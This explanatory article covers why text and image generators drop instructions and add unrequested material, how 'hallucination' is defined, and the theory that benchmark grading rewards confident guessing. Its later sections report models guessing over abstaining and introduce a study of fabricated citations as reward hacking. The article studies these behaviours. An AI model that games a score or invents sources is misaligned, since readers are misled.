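# Hallucination in text and image generators: why they drop instructions and add unrelated material, and whether their drafts can be published unread

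## How the models produce a draft, and the two ways it departs from the request

Generative models are computer programs that answer a written request with text, as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude do, or with pictures, as image generators do. The results are usually fluent and look finished, but they often leave out things the request called for and include things nobody asked for. People who work with the models often call some or all of this "hallucination", though they disagree about what the word covers. These faults matter most to anyone who wants to publish a model's output without reading it.

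Suppose a public library wants a notice of its summer hours. A staff member attaches the timetable, which has the library's telephone number at the bottom, and asks a model for 300 words using only information from the timetable, with no mention of fees and with the telephone number at the end. The staff member also asks for a picture of two children and a green bicycle, with no lettering, to go beside the notice. A current model may well get all of this right. Understanding how it could get some of it wrong requires a rough idea of how models produce text and pictures.

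### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give 44 per cent to "all", 33 to "the", 15 to "your" and 8 to "that". To generate text, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 77 per cent. The model therefore continues from everything it has already produced, including its mistakes.

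The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", split into "un", "believ" and "able". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that 100 tokens of English text come to about 75 words. At that rate, the library's notice is about 400 tokens long, and the model makes a separate prediction for each one. Reasoning models also generate tokens for intermediate working, which is not shown as part of the answer.

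The program need not take the most probable token every time. Usually it samples, which means that it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with 33 per cent comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. The model gives each token *i* a raw score *z*, and the University of Oxford's *Transformers* (2025), a set of lecture slides, states how a temperature *T* turns the scores into probabilities:

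$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A lower temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest candidates, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. If the four percentages above are the values at *T* = 1 and there are no other candidates, the share of "all" rises from 44 to about 58 per cent at *T* = 0.5 and falls to about 35 per cent at *T* = 2.

*Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, shows how the method of choosing tokens affects the way a model continues "The city of Paris is". Choosing the most probable token at each step gives "the capital of France". Sampling from all tokens, including very unlikely ones, gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Sampling only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 90 per cent of the probability, gives a remark about the city's architecture. The second example is exaggerated, but the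 randomness is real, so the library can get a correct notice on one run and a faulty one on the next from the same request.

### The prompt and attention

The model works from what training has left in its network and from the prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to generate, and it is usually longer than what the user typed. Companies add a system prompt before the user's words, without showing it to the user, to set the model's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin note that the system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, runs to thousands of tokens. The prompt also includes the attached timetable and any earlier conversation, so the library's few instructions may be only a small part of it.

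The context window limits how much text a model can handle at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's larger models and compares the window to a working memory. It adds that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, well before the window is full. A timetable and a short request are far below the limit, so overflow cannot explain a missing telephone number. In a long chat, however, chat products can drop the oldest text first. On some paid plans, Claude automatically summarises earlier messages as the limit approaches, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*. An instruction that the librarian typed forty messages ago may then reach the model only in shortened form, or not at all.

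The model uses attention to relate each word in the prompt to the others that bear on it. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the standard design for large language models. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains attention with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road. The model processes "it" before reaching the last word, so a useful internal representation of "it" should draw on both "chicken" and "road".

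Attention does this with a weighted sum. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update the token at position *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

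The dot product in the first formula is large when the query and key are similar, and *d*ₖ is the length of each of those lists. The softmax converts scores to probabilities as in the temperature formula, with *T* set to 1. A model runs many such "heads" side by side, each with its own learned numbers, and stacks the results in dozens of layers.

The library's instructions, its timetable and the half-finished notice all enter the arithmetic in the same form. Nothing in the formula marks "no mention of fees" as a rule and "Saturday, 10 to 1" as information. If the model treats them differently, it learned to do so in training.

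### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more probable. To predict what follows "The square root of 4 is", the model must learn some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it must learn a fact about Virginia Woolf. It also learns which things tend to appear together in documents of a given kind.

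Continuing a text is different from carrying out an instruction. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, published in 2022. One prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Another prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog", and the model produced an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs were plausible continuations on a related subject, but neither carried out the instruction.

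Post-training covers the later stages that deal with this. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but it trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, and only the response counts for the training signal. In preference alignment, a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like it more probable. The preferred response only has to be better than the other, so it can still contain errors. In one published pair, on whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer falsely states that Americans use the word for all processed food in bottles.

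Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model whenever a program can confirm that its response is right. The exercises are usually mathematical, but some concern only the form of the output. In one, the model must write an essay on aluminium cans with three given keywords and more than 30 sentences. The program checks the keywords and the count but not whether the essay is true. A similar program could count the words in the library's notice and look for the telephone number, but a program to confirm that every statement comes from the timetable would be much harder to write.

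### How an image generator produces a picture

The picture may come from a separate model, even when the user asks for it in the same chat window. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2025, describes diffusion models as the dominant design. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. In training, developers add known amounts of random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, at every level from a light grain to pure static, and adjust a neural network until it estimates that noise well. To generate a picture, the program starts from static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats these steps, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture is left.

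Without further direction, this process would produce a picture of anything. A text encoder, a network that is commonly a transformer, provides direction by turning the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoising network takes those numbers as an extra input at every step, which shifts its estimates towards pictures that fit them. A setting called guidance controls how strongly. The words "green bicycle" therefore influence the picture throughout the process, but the program never checks that the picture contains two children and a bicycle, or that the bicycle is green.

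In some newer systems, a language model generates the picture itself. It predicts tokens that stand for pieces of the image, much as it predicts words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. OpenAI used this method in 2025 for image generation in GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues list such token-by-token transformers as an alternative to diffusion. The same network processes the request and generates the image tokens, but it still chooses each token according to probability.

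### Omission and insertion

An omission is something the prompt asked for that the output lacks. An insertion is something in the output that is neither requested nor supported by the prompt or any source supplied with it. Both terms describe how the draft differs from the request, whatever the cause.

The library's notice might come back with opening hours that all match the timetable. The sentence "Items returned late will incur a charge of 20 pence a day" appears near the end, followed by "We look forward to seeing you this summer", which is the last line. The picture shows two cheerful children with a red bicycle, in front of a sign covered in shapes that look like letters but don't spell anything.

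| The request | The draft | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone number at the end | No telephone number | Omission |
| Only what is in the timetable, and no mention of fees | A late fee of 20 pence a day | Insertion |
| A green bicycle | A red bicycle | Omission of the green, insertion of the red |
| No lettering | Garbled letters on a sign | Insertion |

The late fee breaks two instructions. It would be an insertion even if the library did charge 20 pence a day, because the request limited the notice to the timetable, which lists no fees. Whether the fee is real is still important to a borrower who reads the notice.

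The red bicycle belongs under both headings, as any substitution does. A wrong closing time would too, because the right time is missing and an unsupported one is in its place. The definition of insertion is also imprecise. A picture has to have some background, and the request described none, so it seems unreasonable to count a tree behind the children as a fault. Lettering is a clear case of insertion because the request ruled it out. People will have to judge the cases in between, such as a third child in the distance.

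Published classifications use different categories. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls output that departs from the user's request "instruction inconsistency" and output that conflicts with supplied material "context inconsistency". Its example of instruction inconsistency is a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and answers "The capital of France is Paris". By the definitions above, the missing translation is an omission and the answer is an insertion, even though the answer is true. The late fee is closest to "extrinsic hallucination", an older category that the survey also describes, which covers statements that can be neither confirmed nor contradicted from the source.

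### Why neither fault raises an error

A language model has no equivalent of the required field that stops an incomplete form from being submitted, so it can leave out a requested item without an error message. Generation ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token, which it predicts like any other token. After "We look forward to seeing you this summer", that token is likely even if the draft is missing a requested telephone number.

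Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes what the surrounding software reports. Each successful response carries a label for why generation stopped. The most common label means that the model completed its response naturally, and the guide's advice for that case is "Use the response." The notice with the invented fee and no telephone number would carry the same label as a flawless one. Errors are separate and mean that the system failed to process a request, for instance because a customer sent too many in a short time or a message was too long for the chat. Even a refusal to answer comes back as a normal response.

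One kind of omission does leave a record. Programmers can cap the number of tokens in a response, and if the notice reaches the cap before its last line, the telephone number is cut off. The label then shows that the response reached its limit, but this is not treated as an error, so the label helps only if someone has written software that checks it.

Image generators also give no warning when the result departs from the request. A diffusion model runs through its steps and the program saves the picture, even if the prompt asked for a green bicycle and the picture shows a red one.

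## What practitioners mean by "hallucination"

The library's notice left out the telephone number and added a late fee nobody had requested. Practitioners disagree about which of these faults, if either, is a hallucination. The word has at least six current uses, and a draft can contain several hallucinations under one and none under another.

### From sharper pictures to false statements

AI researchers first used "hallucination" to describe something useful. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces an early use to 2000, when computer vision researchers "hallucinated" extra pixels to make a low-resolution picture clearer. The word also had a positive sense when it described filling in missing parts of an image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Later work on automatic captions used it as a criticism,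 for captions that mention objects absent from the picture.

By 2017, machine translation researchers had similarly noticed that neural systems could produce fluent sentences with no connection to the original. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), work published in 2019 looked at how changes to an input sentence could make the translation unrelated to it. In 2020, summarisation researchers applied the word to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true.

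ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 spread the word beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from other fields before that date. The meaning also shifted towards false statements, which Huang and colleagues connect with people's open-ended use of the newer models. Searches for "hallucinate" on Dictionary.com rose by 46 per cent in a year, and it became a word of the year for 2023. The people who had coined the older meanings kept using them.

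### Unfaithful to the source, or false about the world

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary has 2021. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the late fee, adds to the source without contradicting it. In one of their translation examples, the Chinese source sentence means that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is an extrinsic one.

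An extrinsic addition may be true and even helpful as background. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are wary of it anyway, because nobody can check it against the source. Tolerance is very low for summaries and higher for open-ended chat, where designers also want the conversation to be engaging. Ji and colleagues' definition also covers a model that recites a real person's e-mail address from its training data, since the address does not appear in the source.

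This definition is appealing because anyone with the source and the output can apply it without knowing anything else about the subject. It also fits the library's request, which limited the notice to what is in the timetable. It is little help when the prompt contains no source. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and gets the answer Haruki Murakami. The answer is wrong because Jon Fosse won, but it doesn't contradict any source in the prompt.

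Defining hallucination as falsity about the world covers that case. Huang and colleagues call this factuality hallucination and distinguish contradictions of known facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, from fabrications. Their example of a fabrication is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. The argument for this definition is that a false statement can mislead a reader whatever the prompt contained. But applying it requires somebody to find out what is true, and no complete reference work exists for open questions.

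The same sentence can be a hallucination under one definition and not under the other. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might accept it because it is true.

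### Dropped instructions

Huang and colleagues use the word more broadly. They count faithfulness hallucination as well as factuality hallucination, and divide it into instruction inconsistency, context inconsistency and self-contradiction. A model contradicts itself, for example, when it correctly reduces an equation to 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. They include instructions because people now use language models mainly by telling them what to do. Another survey, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2025), also counts content that diverges from the user's input as hallucination.

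*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed classification, with 11 types. One is failure to meet a requirement of the task, such as format, length, subject or tone. "Information omission" applies when the task calls for a complete account of the supplied material and the output leaves details out. "Baseless information" applies when the task calls for strict adherence to that material and the output adds to it. These types cover the missing telephone number and the late fee. The boundaries are usable but not sharp. When two members of the team judged whether errors planted in test items fitted their definitions, they agreed about 81 per cent of the time.

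The best argument for using the word broadly is that ordinary users already do. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had observed. Nearly a quarter of the comments about types of fault concerned wrong or non-existent sources, but 14 per cent concerned answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Some students said the model had ignored attached files, and one mentioned answers that filled in assumptions the user had never made. These students applied the word to omissions as well as insertions, though they were a small group from a single programme, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

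Such a broad term is unhelpful because it covers faults with different remedies. Better reference material may stop a model inventing a fee, but the model left out the library's telephone number even though it was in the timetable. Research on generating text from data calls this second fault "omission". *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) examines how that field classifies hallucination and omission, and argues that researchers are still unclear about important aspects of evaluation.

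### Only confident errors

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to narrow "hallucination" to confident incorrect answers, where a confident answer is one that does not explicitly express uncertainty. "I don't know" is therefore not a hallucination, and neither is "I am not sure, but maybe 1912", even if the year is wrong. Many older definitions require a hallucination to be plausible. Kim and colleagues object that this excludes very little, because current models are fluent by default and almost everything they produce is plausible on the surface. Expressed doubt is a more useful boundary because it gives the reader a reason to check.

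They then divide confident errors by asking the question again in other words, with other instructions or with other sampling settings, but without any added hints. If the model gets it right at least once, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question in psychology: asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If the model never gets it right and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot reach it. For a question that the model first failed to answer correctly, with *c* standing for any of the prompts tried, including the original, the labels are:

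$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)\\
\text{expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \neg\,\mathrm{correct}(c)\ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \mathrm{unsure}(c)\\
\text{confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \neg\,\mathrm{correct}(c)\ \text{ and }\ \neg\,\mathrm{unsure}(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

If any version of the question gets a correct answer, the error is an illusion. If none does but at least one response expresses doubt, the error is not classed as a hallucination. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels for factual questions. Trying more can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

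The formula does not quite match the prose definition. If a model first replies "I don't know" and then answers a reworded question correctly, the formula counts this as a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although the model made no false statement. The formula can also miss a false statement. In tests on two small models, Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to admit uncertainty. The share of confabulations among the wrongly answered questions fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. A reader who had seen only the first, confident answer would have been just as misled.

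The tests also covered only short factual questions, each with a known correct answer. A 300-word notice has no single correct version, and it is unclear how the labels would apply to one that is accurate but lacks a telephone number. The distinction between flagged and unflagged errors still matters to someone deciding whether to publish a draft unread, because software or a person could act on the flag, although how well the uncertainty a model expresses matches its errors is a separate question.

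### A mismatch with a stated reference world

Liu and colleagues try to fit the existing definitions into one. They argue that every use of the word assumes some "reference world" that settles what is true, which may be a document, a database, a web page or the real world. It also assumes a view, meaning the part of that world that the model can see, and a policy for cases in which sources conflict. Given an input *x* and an output *y* that makes a set of claims *C*(*y*), the definition is:

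$$
y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y):\ T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}
$$

Here *W* is the reference world, *P* is the conflict policy, and *T* marks each claim true, false or unknown. Under the formula, one false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination. This is something like an intrinsic hallucination when the reference world is a news article, and a factual error when it is real-world facts.

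Liu and colleagues separate hallucinations from failures to follow instructions. They describe a program that is told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are for confirming and cancelling. If the program reports clicking "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. If it reads the page correctly but ignores its goal, it has made an instruction-following error. By this reasoning, a program that leaves out a telephone number it was told to include has not hallucinated, because an omission is not a claim.

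Defining hallucination against a reference world helps by making researchers state what they are measuring. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean for a technique to reduce hallucinations by 40 per cent. The answer depends on the reference world, because a model could stay closer to documents while getting more facts wrong.

The definition probably doesn't cover all the earlier ones. Extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source leaves open, so *T* should mark them unknown, but the formula counts only false claims. Liu and colleagues mark an invented population figure for a fictional country as unknown, for example. An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating the source as complete and anything it leaves out as false, as Liu and colleagues do for a news article, but that is a strong assumption about most documents. They also describe hallucination as a wrong belief about the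 reference world, and exclude cases where a model is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. The formula doesn't refer to belief, so it would still count a false claim from such a model.

### All output alike

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, took a different view in a December 2023 post, writing that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do." He called the models "dream machines" and said that prompts direct their dreams. In his account, the result is usually useful, and people call it hallucination only when they judge it factually incorrect.

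This describes the mechanism well, since a language model generates the correct opening hours and the invented fee in the same way. But as a definition, it doesn't help anyone count errors or compare two models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Karpathy accepted that hallucinations can be a problem when people use the models as personal assistants, and he saw room to make such assistants more reliable.

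### One draft under six definitions

Suppose the library's notice has a third fault, giving Saturday's closing time as 2 o'clock where the timetable has 1, and that the library really does charge 20 pence a day for late items. The table leaves out the picture because these definitions are for text, and a separate proposal for images would reserve "hallucination" for additions.

| Use of the word | No telephone number | Late fee, true but not in the timetable | Wrong closing time | Total |
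|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the source | No | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | 2 |
| False about the world | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Wide use, including dropped instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Confident error | No | No | Yes, unless the draft expresses doubt | 1 or 0 |
| Mismatch with a reference world, here the timetable | No | Only if the timetable counts as complete | Yes | 1 or 2 |
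| All output alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | The whole draft, correct hours included |

If the library had abolished late fees, the notice's claim about the fee would be false as well as unsupported, adding one to each of the counts for falsity and confident error. The missing telephone number counts as a separate fault only in the wide sense of "hallucination". A company could therefore truthfully say that its model produced no hallucinations, in any of the narrower senses, in a batch of notices that all lacked a telephone number.

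### How researchers apply the word

Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and collected 333 definitions of AI hallucination. They found no consistent meaning, and some definitions listed characteristics that contradicted those in others. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues found similar variation in 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged the output.

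In 2024 Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) report in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that this work, too, documented shifting definitions, along with a gap between how researchers define the term and how affected users experience the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, Venkit's team also found that the share of papers defining the word had fallen steadily since 2021.

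Kim and colleagues' own audit is more recent. They took 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition:

| Definition in the paper | Share of 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| Confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to the source | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

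The 35 per cent probably overstates support for Kim and colleagues' proposal, since it includes papers that require only plausibility, which they consider too weak. The audit's scheme also has no category for dropped instructions, so it cannot show how common the wide use is among researchers.

They also surveyed 24 first authors of papers on the subject. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers endorse the narrow definition more often than they use it, and that a published "hallucination rate" may well include answers worded as uncertain.

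### Objections to the word itself

Some critics would drop the word "hallucination". In medicine it means a perception without a stimulus, and Østergaard and colleagues, writing in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, objected that AI systems have no sensory perceptions and that their errors come from data and prompts. They also considered the metaphor stigmatising because it links a machine's faults to a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. Von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, makes the first objection more bluntly, arguing that a model that produces an unfounded statement is simply wrong, as any statistical model can be.

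Ji and colleagues had defended the comparison on the narrower ground that a hallucination is hard to tell from a real perception, and hallucinated text is hard to spot among the rest. That similarity explains why the word caught on, but a patient is fooled by their own hallucination, whereas a chatbot's hallucinated text fools the reader. The defence also doesn't answer the charge of stigma.

Hicks and colleagues (2024) proposed the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without regard for truth. They argue that a model is indifferent to whether its output is true and does not misperceive anything. Müller and colleagues take the criticism seriously but reply that it does not solve the practical problem, since users still encounter confident falsehoods and have to decide what to do about them.

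"Confabulation" is the clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without any intention to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't refer to perception, though Maleki and colleagues point out that it too is associated with mental illness. Kim and colleagues think it fits only errors in which the knowledge is missing or inaccessible, so they keep "hallucination" as the general term. "Fabrication" has no clinical associations. About 40 per cent of respondents in Venkit's survey preferred it, and Maleki and colleagues consider "fact fabrication" a viable replacement.

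Liu and colleagues reply to all such proposals that the word "hallucination" is now too entrenched to ban. They are probably right, and a new name would not settle which errors it covers. "Confabulation", "fabrication" and "bullshit" all describe things a model puts into its output, so anyone who adopted one of them would still need another word for omissions such as the missing telephone number.

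## The view that models invent because guessing is rewarded

One explanation for invented details is that models guess for the same reason as students in an exam where a blank answer earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, develops this idea into a theory. The team asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

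The team uses "hallucination" for plausible false statements like these. It argues that a pretrained model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that.

### Why pretraining produces errors

The argument about pretraining is that a model can reliably write valid statements only if it can, in effect, tell them from invalid ones, so it will make errors where the two are hard to tell apart.

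To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take all the plausible statements that a model might generate and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text, and the other half are random picks from *E*. The model passes an item as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set. The result is a lower limit on the model's own error rate:

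$$
\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta
$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements that it would classify as valid and how often those statements occur in the training text.

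The proof starts by doubling the misjudged share, which gives the share of errors that the model passes plus the share of valid items that it rejects. Each error that it passes has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates those errors at least as often as their share of the set. The valid items that it rejects make up some share of the training text, and by the definition of *δ* the model generates rejected statements at a rate no more than *δ* below that share. Some of these statements are errors and count towards err. The others are valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so their total probability can't exceed |*V*|/|*E*|. Subtracting that ratio and *δ* from the doubled share gives the bound.

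The bound matters for facts such as birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones is about half a per cent. Nothing in a name predicts a birthday, so the model can only recall dates it has seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has not seen with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

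The "about" covers some corrections. With *s* for the share of statements that occur once and *N* for the number of training examples, the theorem for birthdays is:

$$
\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta
$$

The guaranteed minimum holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is about 18 per cent with 100 million birthday statements, but only about 8 per cent with one million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method exists with an error rate close to *s*, so the estimate is nearly exact for large samples.

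Under the bound, a model can avoid errors if *δ* is large. A model that always responds "I don't know" never errs, but it is badly calibrated, because its training text is full of answers. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because if scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would fit the text better, training will tend to make that change. The pretrained version of GPT-4 was in fact well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In this theory, then, a model that imitates text accurately will make some false statements.

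Arbitrary facts are only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, meaning one that doesn't represent the task well. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, got the answer by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues also list falsehoods in the training text, prompts unlike anything in it, and problems that are too hard to compute as sources of error.

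### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points for giving it and 0 for abstaining. Even at 1 per cent, answering has the higher expected score, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

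$$
p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}
$$

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model's confidence is 60 per cent, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% sure | Better choice |
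|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks responses on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair response that contains false statements.

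OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, shows how this can mislead. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. With a deduction of three points per error, it would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56. Neither model was working under this rule, but both would have scored higher under it by abstaining on every question. Even the newer, more cautious model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

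The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is weaker because a benchmark score doesn't itself change a model. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause false statements, and says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues support this plausible claim with a theorem and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different marking rules.

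### Printing the marking scheme on the exam

They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. Each prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, and would give the points for a right answer, a wrong one and "I don't know". They call these "explicit confidence targets". Another name for the approach is an open rubric, because the prompt includes the marking scheme.

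India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and some tests of false statements in language models already do the same. One of the two changes Kalai and colleagues want is for tests to state the threshold, which most existing tests leave out. When the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less often does better under a heavy penalty and one that answers more often does better under a light penalty, so developers can't agree on which is better. If the test states the threshold, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. An auditor could check whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

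The other change is to add the rule to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in software. A separate test for false statements would have little influence if hundreds of other tests kept rewarding guesses.

The scheme oversimplifies real use by treating all errors as equally bad and by counting a biography with one false date the same as one with ten. Kalai and colleagues accept both points. They also caution that giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful.

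*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that no marking scheme can work, because a transformer has no internal state that corresponds to ignorance. On this account, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, which the model produces in contexts like those where it appeared in training. When those cues are missing, the model invents an answer.

The SimpleQA figures count against the strongest version of this claim. If abstentions had nothing to do with ignorance, the newer model should have lost about half of its right answers by abstaining on half of the questions. Instead, it gave almost as many right answers as the older model and made about a third as many errors. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and the remaining errors suggest that the newer one often failed to detect gaps in its knowledge. Whether a model has a usable internal signal of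 its own ignorance is a separate empirical question.

### Fake citations as a test

References are useful for studying the effect of rewards because a fake one looks as convincing as a real one to anybody who doesn't check. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent references because convincing fakes are rewarded. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for, such as by giving an answer that looks sourced but isn't. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and planned analysis before querying any model.

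The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine, divided equally into three groups. Questions in the first group were about well-known works, and those in the second were about real but rarely cited ones. Questions in the third had no correct citation, so any work a model offered was a fabrication. Twelve open models answered every question. They came from three families, each with a pretrained "base" version and versions from three successive stages of post-training.

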